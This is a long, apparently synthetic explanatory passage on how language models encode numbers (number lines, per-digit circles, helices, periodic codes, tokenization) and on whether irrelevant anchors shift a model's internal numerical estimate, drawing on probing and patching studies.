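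To check that the neurons weren't just responding to particular digits, the team compared their responses to numerals and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between responses to the two formats was about 0.6 to 0.7 for neurons with bell-shaped responses, against 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. So these neurons seem to respond partly to size and partly to the written form. The team tested only the numbers 1 to 40, a narrow range, and did not alter these neurons' activity to see whether the models' answers would change.

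Wu and colleagues also derive why a logarithmic line might be useful. Suppose the line has a fixed length and the model can only distinguish positions that are far enough apart. To tell common numbers apart most reliably, it should give each number a stretch of line in proportion to how often it occurs. If the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, its position is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

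which grows approximately as the logarithm of n. This is an ideal for the line as a whole, and the mixture of rising, falling and bell-shaped neurons shows that real models follow it only loosely.

### Does the line affect the answer?

A model can contain information about size and fail to use it. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear probes on the models' internal vectors identified the larger number with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. But the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number.

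Cacioli directly tested whether models use the magnitude direction by pushing vectors along it while a model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In Llama, a push at layer 5 changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction. At layer 23, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push, even though the logarithmic pattern was clearest there.

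This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Cacioli found the direction with a probe that had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers. Such a probe can fit any set of labels perfectly, so its perfect score doesn't show that it found the direction the model uses. A separate check showed that the main axis of variation also followed size, but other directions could have passed that check too. Cacioli also pushed along only one direction, so the model may use size at layer 23 in a form that the push did not change.

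The effects were also small, and the contrast between layers is uncertain. The paper gives two figures for the average change at layer 23, 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and only the larger fits the reported ratio of 1.2. In Mistral, the early push had 2.9 times the effect of a random push and the late push had 2.3 times, so the two layers hardly differed. The whole analysis was exploratory, because the planned version used plain digits and the models already answered almost all of its questions correctly.

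Cacioli's later paper repeated the approach in Llama with a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. Again the effect was large at layer 5 and tiny at layer 16. But a push that made the model more confident at layer 5 made it less confident at layer 8. This is evidence against a single line that keeps the same meaning throughout the network.

Late layers may seem inactive because the model has already moved the information to another token. When Zhu and colleagues changed Mistral-7B's vectors at the number tokens during addition, the effect was large before layer 14. After layer 20, the vector at the last token of the prompt mattered instead. A direction learned at the number's position could be useless by then, even if the model is still using the number's size at the end of the prompt.

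The same experiments show that a probe can mislead by finding a value the model doesn't use. In "5678 + 1234", a probe at the 7 can read the value of the digits so far, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector there with one from the same position in 9999, where the value so far is 999. If the model used that value, the sum should have risen to over 11,000. It rose only from 6,912 to 6,932, as if the 7 alone had become a 9, so the model was using the digit at that position.

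There is better evidence that models use encoded size when they compare two numbers. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. They trained a method to find the parts of a vector that correspond to the difference between the logarithms of the bare numbers and the difference between the logarithms of the units. Swapping these parts between prompts steered the answers in the predicted direction more reliably than swapping parts trained to hold the two lengths on a common scale.

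The models thus seem to weigh "110 is more than 1.2" against "metres are longer than centimetres" instead of converting both lengths to the same unit and comparing them. The swap shows that logarithmic differences in size can influence an answer, but the swapped parts covered 1,024 dimensions, far more than the one dimension of a line. In comparative anchoring, where the first question is such a comparison, the model could carry forward the difference between its answer and the anchor without having shifted either number.

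Another intervention by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to the shifted representation account. They pushed Mistral-7B's vectors towards larger numbers at the end of an addition problem, just before the model answered, and kept pushing as it wrote each new token. A push across layers 14 to 19 produced a larger answer in 73 percent of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it changed the answer from 6,455 to 12,515, while the same push in layers 25 to 30 left the answer unchanged. Shifting an internal quantity can therefore raise the number a model writes. But the researchers created this shift themselves while the model was adding, so the experiment leaves open whether a slot machine's 114 would cause a similar shift while a model recalls the weight of a pelican.

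## What do digit-wise and periodic codes add, and how does tokenization matter?

A position on a line gives a number's approximate size, but a model that adds 347 and 231 has to get every digit right. Zhu and colleagues' linear readings were too rough for that. Since models often add correctly, they must hold the exact number in some other form. One candidate is a *digit code*, which holds each decimal digit separately. Another is a *periodic code*, which repeats every T numbers.

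These codes matter for anchoring because a small disturbance to them can change the number a lot. Changing one digit of 375 can turn it into 374, 325 or 875, whereas a small shift along a number line changes the number only slightly.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' arithmetic errors. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers with a sum below 1,000, most of its wrong answers missed by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the model had added noisy positions on a number line, most wrong answers should have been right next to the correct one.

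The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 percent when the tens digit did and 92 percent when the hundreds digit did. If it had compared the numbers by their positions on a number line, it should have done best when the hundreds digit differed, because those numbers were at least 100 apart.

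To look for digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each decimal place. It maps a vector to a point on a circle, where the digit d belongs at

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

The digits sit around this circle like the hours on a clock face, so 9 is next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of numbers left out of their training data 91 percent of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92 percent in Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20 percent accuracy.

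A probe that put the whole number on one circle was right less than 1 percent of the time. This is a harder task than placing each digit on its own circle, because 2,000 numbers on one circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while ten digits are 36 degrees apart. The result shows that exact values can be recovered more accurately from the digits, but the model could still represent the number's approximate size as well.

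Levy and Geva then tested whether the model uses these circles. While Llama-3-8B processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped the signs of the two components that a probe reads. This moves the point halfway round the circle and should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. A comparable shift along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time.

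The circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but the researchers also multiplied the reversed components by 19, about the largest factor they could use before the model stopped answering with numbers. An effect that requires such a large change is weak evidence that the model normally relies on this code alone, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that other codes may exist too.

### A line and four circles

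The circle for the last digit is already a periodic code, since it repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined it with circles of other periods and a straight line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their model of the vector for a number a, every entry is a weighted sum of the same nine terms:

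a,
cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2),
cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5),
cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10),
cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

With the linear term and a single circle, the numbers would form a helix, because each step up in value moves the point forward along the line and around the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

Two numbers can be close on one part of the helix and far apart on another:

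| Part of the helix | From 17 to 18 | From 17 to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 10 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 36° | 0° |
| Period 100 | 3.6° | 36° |

The numbers 17 and 18 are neighbours on the line, but they are at opposite points of the period-2 circle because one is odd and the other even. The numbers 17 and 27 coincide on three circles. Whether 18 or 27 is closer to 17 overall depends on how heavily each circle is weighted. In GPT-J, the longer periods mostly have larger weights, and distances keep growing across the range from 0 to 99, with a ripple every ten numbers.

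To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with a helix fitted to a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the new number's actual vector, the circles without the line, a polynomial in the number, and a generic fit. The generic fit used the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, with no assumption about their shape. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

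| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Generic fit | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| If x − a = 0, what is x? | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

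On addition problems, the helix reproduces 86 percent of the effect of the actual vector. Leaving out the line reduces this effect only slightly, but size can still matter, because the period-100 circle turns only once between 0 and 99 and so also indicates roughly how large a number is.

The helix does worse than the generic fit on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0, so the vectors must contain something useful that the formula leaves out. The equation is the most relevant of these tasks to anchoring, because the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. The helix accounts for about two thirds of the effect on that task. If attention heads copy an anchor to the answer, they may also copy information that the helix doesn't capture.

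The formula may not suit an anchor of 114 either. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation breaks sharply at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles. They call the method the Clock algorithm, after one that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer. For 17 + 25, it works as follows in GPT-J:

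1. The model represents 17 and 25 as helices at their own token positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position in the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for 42. On each circle, this means adding two angles. On the period-10 circle, going five steps on from 7 leads past 0 to 2, and on the period-100 circle, 17 and 25 steps lead to 42.
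4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention heads, convert the new helix into logits. The token "42" scores highest because it fits all the circles at once.

Patching supports this division of labour. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs produced 95 percent of the effect of patching all the MLPs. At some layers, patching in the nine-term helix for the sum worked better than patching in a generic fit with 27 dimensions.

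The third step is the weakest point. The MLPs could add angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum had a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which may also use other methods.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. About 74 percent of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. An answer that is off by 10 has the correct position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and is only 36 degrees from the correct position on the period-100 circle.

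The circles also provide precision that a line lacks. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80 percent of the time. So a probe can find a number line that fits very well but is far too imprecise for the addition the model performs.

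### When 231 looks closer to 331 than 357 does

A digit code makes numbers that share digits look alike even if their sizes differ. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, looked for this effect in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama-3.1 models. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

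They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The numerical measure uses a logarithmic scale and, for positive numbers, equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The other is *edit distance*, the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another.

The two measures differ on whether 231 or 357 is closer to 331. The numerical distance from 331 is 0.30 for 231 and 0.07 for 357, so 357 is closer. But 231 is closer when counting digit replacements, because turning 331 into 231 takes one and turning it into 357 takes two.

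On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone 21 percent, and the two together 73 percent. Marking the numbers as strings in the prompt, by writing str(331), raised the share that edit distance explained on its own to 31 percent. Marking them as integers, with int(331), lowered it to 16 percent, which weakened the effect of a number's spelling but did not remove it.

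The mixture can also lead to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models they needed a compound with a concentration of, for example, 785 parts per million, and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar digits (here, 685) over the numerically closer one in 37 percent of such cases, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41 percent.

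Probes on Llama-3.1-8B also found traces of both numerical distance and edit distance inside the model. The output of a probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap between the two distances is inevitable, since numbers of similar size often share their first digits.

Comparative anchoring begins with this kind of comparison. If a model judges numbers partly by their written digits, an anchor of 231 could make it more likely to answer 331 than the number's size would justify. An experiment that varies only the size of the anchor would not detect this effect.

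### What a tokenizer does to "114"

Models have to build all of these codes from tokens, and tokenizers divide numbers differently. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the same for OpenAI's recent open-weight models, while Qwen, PaLM and the early Llama models split numbers into single digits. Mistral-7B does too, and in Cacioli's list of token IDs it also has a separate token for the space before the number, so "114" would take four positions.

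In Llama 3, 114 is a single token, so it enters the model as one vector. That vector can hold the number's size, digits and phases from the start, but the model has to learn them separately for each of the thousand number tokens.

In Qwen, 114 takes up three positions, one for each digit. The vector at the first 1 cannot contain the complete number, which could still turn out to be 1, 17 or 1,400. The model can assemble 114 only at the 4, where attention brings in the two earlier digits. This seems to happen in the early layers, since Levy and Geva's probes, which read Mistral-7B's numbers from the last digit, worked well from about layer 3.

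Llama 3 has a similar problem with numbers above 999, which it splits into several tokens. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* recovered the second-to-last token of a number from the vector at its last token with 99 percent accuracy in a small Llama 3 model. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens.

Tokenization affects how an anchor could reach the answer. If attention heads copy the token "114" in Llama 3, they can directly raise the logit of 114 as a complete answer. In Qwen, they would first raise the logit of "1", which is also the first digit of 12 and 1.5, so the anchor could influence the answer's first digit without conveying the anchor's size. An experimenter who wants to patch out the anchor has to replace at least three vectors in Qwen, but only one in Llama 3.

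Tokenization doesn't fully explain the internal geometry. The jump in distance that Cacioli found between 9 and 10 is about as large in Llama 3, where both numbers are single tokens, as in models that split 10 into two tokens. The extra digit seems to affect the geometry even when the model never receives it as a separate token.

### Tokens on the output side

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the tokens a model has to write shape its internal codes more than the tokens it reads do. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the input and output tokens separately. One model read 347 and 231 as whole tokens but wrote the answer, 578, as three separate digits. They reversed the order of the digits, so the models wrote the units first and could work out each digit without knowing the later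 ones.

Probes at the equals sign could decode all three digits of the answer in models that wrote it as one token. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could decode only the first digit, and their accuracy on the other two was near chance. Splitting the input into digits made little difference to this pattern, but it did affect accuracy on the sums. Of the models that wrote whole numbers, the best that read whole numbers got 85 percent of sums right, and the best that read digits got 99 percent.

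When digits are in the normal order, the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the next digit. In this order, models that wrote one digit at a time also held some information about later digits. Probes recovered the second digit 29 percent of the time in the model that also read one digit at a time, and 69 percent of the time in the model that read each number whole.

These four-layer models were trained only on addition, so the result may not hold for large models. If it does, a Qwen model about to give a pelican's weight as 12 kg may have determined little beyond the "1". It would need a rough estimate of the weight to choose that digit, but it might not yet have a complete internal estimate that the anchor could shift as a single quantity.

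Differences in tokenization also make comparisons between models harder to interpret. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number tokenization without mentioning the difference. The SynAnchors ranking includes Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral models, so it mixes the two types of tokenization as well.

### A spike in the spectrum may not be a usable code

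Researchers often look for a periodic code by taking the vectors for 0 to 999 in order and computing their spectrum, which shows how strongly the vectors repeat at each period. The spectrum typically has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a spike at some period does not guarantee that a linear probe can sort the numbers by their remainder when divided by that period. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit.

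Their proof uses a simple construction that places each number n at

A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 17 lies at 35.03, 27 at 35.06 and 18 at 40.03. Numbers with the same last digit form separate clusters, which a probe can tell apart. With B = 31, the positions are 66, 97 and 71, and the groups are mixed along the whole line. A linear probe can only cut this line into ten stretches, and the best cuts identify the last digit about 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

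The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends on how far apart the average positions of the ten groups are, and changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. Changing B does alter the spread within each group, but the spectrum at that period does not measure this spread. The theorem shows that the power at any period T can be arbitrarily large while no linear classifier beats the guessing rate of 1/T by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

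A linear probe can do better than chance even when there is no power at a period, contrary to another part of the theorem. Suppose four even numbers lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly. The theorem's claim does hold for probes that rely on differences between the group averages.

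Trained models can also show a strong periodic spectrum without a readable digit code. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number vectors had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a probe could not read the last digit from them at all. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text produces the same spectral spikes.

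Tokenization also affects which codes a model learns. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, those that handled long numbers in three-digit pieces developed clean codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. To produce each piece of the answer, these models had to add two pieces and any carry modulo 1,000, since each multiple of 1,000 carries into the next piece, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. Models given every number as a single token did not have to do modular addition, and their codes varied with the training method and the random starting point.

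Large pretrained models mostly have usable codes. In Llama-3-8B, linear probes on the number embeddings recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, but did no better than chance for 7. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact number, using a probe built from sine and cosine waves. On numbers left out of its training, the probe was nearly perfect for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, and it consistently beat linear and logarithmic probes.

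Kadlčík and colleagues take this as evidence against Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the two tests use different standards. A linear probe that decodes 571 as 575 fails if only the exact number counts, even though its error is under 1 percent.

Some evidence also suggests that the wave pattern affects the answers. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe decoded the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. Adjusting these four embeddings to fit the pattern cut the error rate in additions involving those numbers from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. But OLMo 2 32B lacks the clear pattern and still got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so a model can add accurately without it.

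*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that wave-based probes fitted on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic, but probes fitted on arithmetic did not work reliably on ordinary sentences. A probe trained on arithmetic could therefore misread the slot machine's 114 in an anchoring prompt.

### How several codes fit in one vector

The model can give each of these codes its own set of directions in the vector and add them together:

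vector ≈ size + digits + periodic terms + everything else

If the codes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, a probe for one code picks up little of the others. So one team can find a line, another a circle for each digit, and a third a helix, sometimes in the same family of models.

The digit code and the helix also overlap. The circle for the last digit is identical to the period-10 part of the helix, because adding whole turns doesn't change an angle, and both put 17 and 27 at 252 degrees. They differ in the tens digit. Between 19 and 20, the digit code's tens circle jumps by 36 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle moves by only 3.6. Evidence for a circle at the last digit therefore supports both codes, and only the higher digits can distinguish them.

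This mixture complicates the idea that an anchor simply pulls an internal estimate towards itself. Suppose a model averages the vectors for an estimate of 10 and an anchor of 20. On an evenly spaced line, the result is 15. But on the period-10 circle, 10 and 20 are both at 0 degrees, so their average is too, while 15 is at 180 degrees. The averaged vector therefore encodes a magnitude of 15 but a last digit of 0, and the number the model writes depends on which of these the later layers use.

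## Does an anchor shift the model's internal representation of its estimate?

Since one vector can encode a magnitude of 15 and a last digit of 0, "the anchor shifts the estimate" could mean several things inside a model. A precise version starts from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which the model turns into its answer. Call this vector h(8) when the model is about to give the pelican's weight as 8 kg, and h(114) when it is about to give 114 kg. On the shifted representation account, the slot-machine sentence changes h(8) to

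(1 − w) × h(8) + w × h(114),

where w is the anchor's share. With a share of 0 the anchor does nothing, and with a share of 1 the model answers 114.

This explains anchoring only if the vector moves along directions that encode the estimate and that movement changes the answer.

### What a 10 percent share would do to each code

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding. It shows what each code would hold if the unanchored estimate were 8 kg, the anchor were 114 and the share were 10 percent.

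On an evenly spaced line, the new estimate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 114, or 18.6 kg. On a logarithmic line, the model averages the logarithms, which gives 8^0.9 × 114^0.1, or about 10.4 kg. The difference grows with more extreme anchors. An anchor of 1,140 kg would raise the estimate to about 121 kg on the evenly spaced line but only to about 13 kg on the logarithmic one.

| Code | What it holds after the anchor |
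|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 18.6 |
| Logarithmic line | 10.4 |
| Digit code | Still 0, 0 and 8, each turned 3° to 4° towards the anchor's digit |
| Circle with period 2 | No change |
| Circle with period 5 | 5.8° towards 9 (neighbouring numbers are 72° apart) |
| Circle with period 10 | 4.1° towards 7 (neighbours are 36° apart) |
| Circle with period 100 | 2.1° towards 9 (neighbours are 3.6° apart) |

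A digit code treats the two numbers as 008 and 114. None of the three digits shifts far enough to become another digit, but in a model that writes one digit at a time, the small shifts make a first digit of "1" slightly more likely. An estimate of 1.5 also begins with 1, so a high anchor could sometimes lower the estimate.

The periodic components barely change phase. On the period-10 circle, the anchor's share would have to reach about 28 percent for the nearest digit to change from 8 to 7. Relative to the spacing between adjacent numbers, the phase shifts most on the period-100 circle, but it shifts towards 14, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on that circle.

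If a vector combines an even line with these circles, the line is at 18.6 while the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 still encode a last digit of 8. An answer of 18 would be close to the line's value and match those three circles, so the estimate might jump from 8 to 18 instead of rising gradually. With a logarithmic line at 10.4, the original 8 might still be the best fit.

In the same model, the anchoring index equals w on an even line, because the estimates after a high and a low anchor differ by w times the distance between the anchors. On a logarithmic line, the logarithmic index that Jhang used equals w. An average index of 0.34 would then mean an average share of 34 percent, but that average could still come from a mixture of estimates that copy the anchor and estimates that ignore it.

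Real models don't necessarily mix vectors this way. The residual stream adds contributions without first shrinking what is already there, and different layers could change different codes by different amounts. The 10 percent share is also arbitrary.

### Can a probe read the estimate before the model writes it?

One could test the hypothesis directly by training a probe to predict the model's upcoming estimate on prompts without anchors, then applying it to prompts with anchors and measuring how far its predictions shift. No published study appears to have done this for an irrelevant anchor along a magnitude, digit or helical direction. Owusu and colleagues measure competition between answer letters, and Huang and colleagues' patching score doesn't show the direction of an anchor's effect.

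A suitable probe seems possible. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue. They sampled 100 continuations of each series, then trained probes to predict the samples' mean, median and spread from the vectors at the last token of the prompt. The probes identified the next number's order of magnitude more than 90 percent of the time. For series between −1 and 1, their predictions of the mean had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series.

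Llama-2-7B writes one digit at a time, so these results suggest that it has information about the whole number before it writes the first digit, whereas the small addition models studied by Baeumel and colleagues mostly did not. However, the probes used by Piskorz and colleagues were small neural networks that read eight layers at once. Probes this flexible may partly compute the forecast from information about the series, instead of reading a forecast the model has already made.

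An anchoring probe would also have to be accurate enough to detect a shift such as 8 to 10.4, an increase of 30 percent. The magnitude probe of Yuchi and colleagues was precise enough for this on a fixed template, but its errors were larger on scientific papers, where such a shift would be hard to see without averaging over many prompts.

### Readings that follow earlier answers

The closest existing evidence comes from Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They asked two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models for facts such as birth years, populations and areas. Before each question, the prompt listed similar questions with their answers. For example, a question about the area of Sapporo, which is about 1,100 square kilometres, came after the areas of Anaheim and Gdynia, given as 131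 and 135.

The models' answers tended to follow the average of the example answers, even after Takagi and colleagues statistically controlled for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models.

They also trained linear probes to read the requested quantity from the model's vectors, and applied them at the final question mark of prompts with eight examples. The probes' readings also followed the average of the examples. In the Llama models, this link strengthened through the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then weakened. In the Qwen models, it fell at first, rose more slowly and peaked again in the late layers.

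The shifted representation account predicts this result, but at least two other explanations are possible. The examples are answers to the same kind of question and are often similar in size, so a model could reasonably infer that the next answer will be similar, whereas it could not infer anything about pelicans from a number on a slot machine.

The probes may also have detected the example answers. In another experiment in the same paper, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did. If a probe responds to any year in the vector, a higher reading could mean either that the estimate has moved or that the estimate is unchanged and the vector also contains traces of the example answers.

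The probe readings also correlated less with the models' answers than with the examples, and this gap widened with model size. Takagi and colleagues suggest that larger models retrieve what they have memorised in ways that a linear probe misses. They did not restore the readings to their original values to see whether the answers would recover. They used rank correlations, which show whether two quantities rise together but not by how much, so the results can't distinguish 18.6 from 10.4.

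### An irrelevant number can be present and hardly matter

A model's internal state at the end of a prompt can contain information about an irrelevant number that has little effect on the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) added a sentence such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches" to school maths problems. The study used ten versions of each prompt, which differed only in the last digit of the irrelevant number, and recorded the vector at the last token in Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers up to four times.

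Subtracting the average of the ten versions' vectors from each one removed what the versions had in common. A probe could then identify the digit 96 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the stage of processing. An ordinary probe, applied to each prompt separately, identified it only 14 to 30 percent of the time, because the digit changes the vector very little. The vectors for the ten versions differed 3 to 6 percent as much as the vectors for different questions.

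Changing the digit altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6 percent of the sets of ten. The trace also doesn't look much like a position on a number line. When a probe trained on the digits of relevant numbers guessed wrong, its guesses were no closer to the true digit than random ones. The same kind of probe could also read irrelevant numbers. A colour word in the irrelevant sentence left an equally readable trace.

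Merin wasn't testing anchoring, and the experiment would be a weak test of it. The change from 43 to 49 is small, and a maths problem has an answer to calculate, so an anchor has less scope to influence the response than it would with a guess. Ouro also writes one digit at a time, so an effect on later digits would not show up in the first token.

The experiment still shows why finding the 114 in the vector at the end of a pelican prompt would not prove that the model uses it there. In another of Merin's tests, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country. From layer 12 onwards, a simple readout could identify the country from the vector at the last token 92 to 100 percent of the time. But replacing that entire vector had no effect on the answer at any tested layer up to 20. When the vector at the city's name was replaced in layers 4 to 12 with one for a city in another country,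 the model named that country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts. The probes of Takagi and colleagues could also be detecting information that the model doesn't use at that position, since they read the vector at the question mark, a few tokens before the answer begins.

### What happens when researchers shift the estimate themselves

Interventions show what a model's answer would look like if an anchor shifted its internal estimate. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions in Llama 2 13B that track facts such as birth years. They then moved the model's vectors along these directions by amounts from −1 to 1, which covered the range of positions in their data.

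The model correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushes of 0.1 and 0.2 along the main birth-year direction did not change this answer. A push of 0.3 changed it to 1929, one of 0.5 to 1932, and those from 0.7 to 1 all changed it to 1941. In the opposite direction, even a push of −0.1 changed it to 1887, and stronger pushes gave erratic answers, including 1619 and 1888.

Even when a representation shifts smoothly, the model's answer can stay the same and then change abruptly. Small anchoring effects could be too weak to change the answer to a well-known fact, which would fit the finding that anchors have little effect on confident answers. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the internal estimate stayed the same.

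The jumps may also reflect which numbers are common in the text the model learned from. The model originally gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. A push of 0.2 changed this to 1.3 billion and a push of 0.5 to 7.5 billion, figures that texts often give for China and the world. The shifted vector may therefore set a rough size, while associations learned from text supply the specific number.

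These pushes, and the similar ones that Zhu and colleagues applied during addition, did not come from an anchor, so they show only that a shift could change an estimate.

### Numbers printed on images

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) also uses probing to study anchoring in *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text. Shalankin printed "Rate this image as X/10" on 700 street scenes from 14 cities, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models then rated each image's visual appeal from 0 to 10.

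The printed number explained between 18 and 77 percent of the variance in the scores, depending on the model. In Qwen3-VL-4B, its average effect was about two and a half times that of blurring or compressing the images. The most extreme case was Qwen3-VL-8B, which copied the anchors 2, 4, 6 and 8 exactly for every image when asked for a score without step-by-step reasoning.

It is hard to explain the same score for every image as a partial shift toward the anchor. If the anchor made up 50 percent of the score, an anchor of 8 would move one image from 3 to 5.5 and another from 7 to 7.5, so their scores would still differ. For every image to get the same score, the anchor's share would have to be 100 percent, or close enough for rounding to hide the differences. A simpler explanation is that the model copies the number or obeys the printed text as an instruction.

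Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three models. "Score: X/10" had the largest effects, although it isn't phrased as a command. "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the smallest. The bare "X/10" did not measurably affect Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model.

For the five models that could run locally, Shalankin trained one probe at each layer to identify the printed number, and another to predict the score the model gave the image without a number. The table shows the layer where the first probe's accuracy levelled off and the layer where the second probe did best. R² is the share of variance in the scores that the second probe explained.

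| Model | Anchor accuracy levels off | Best layer for the score | R² for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14 | 21 | 0.85 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 12 | 16 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 34 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12 | 29 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 20 | 0.69 |

In four of the five models, the anchor is fully readable well before the score is most readable, so it could influence the judgment. Shalankin describes this gap as common to all five, but in Gemma-3-4B both happen at layer 34, although the anchor is already over 98 percent readable at layer 12.

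Shalankin fitted and tested the score probe only on clean images. The missing step is to apply it to images with numbers printed on them. Suppose the probe reads 5 for a clean street scene, and printing an "8" on the image raises the model's score to 8. If the probe's reading also rises towards 8, the anchor has probably shifted the model's judgment of the image. If the reading stays at 5, the anchor changed the answer in some other way. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that copied anchors exactly, was available only through an online interface, which gave no access to its internal vectors.

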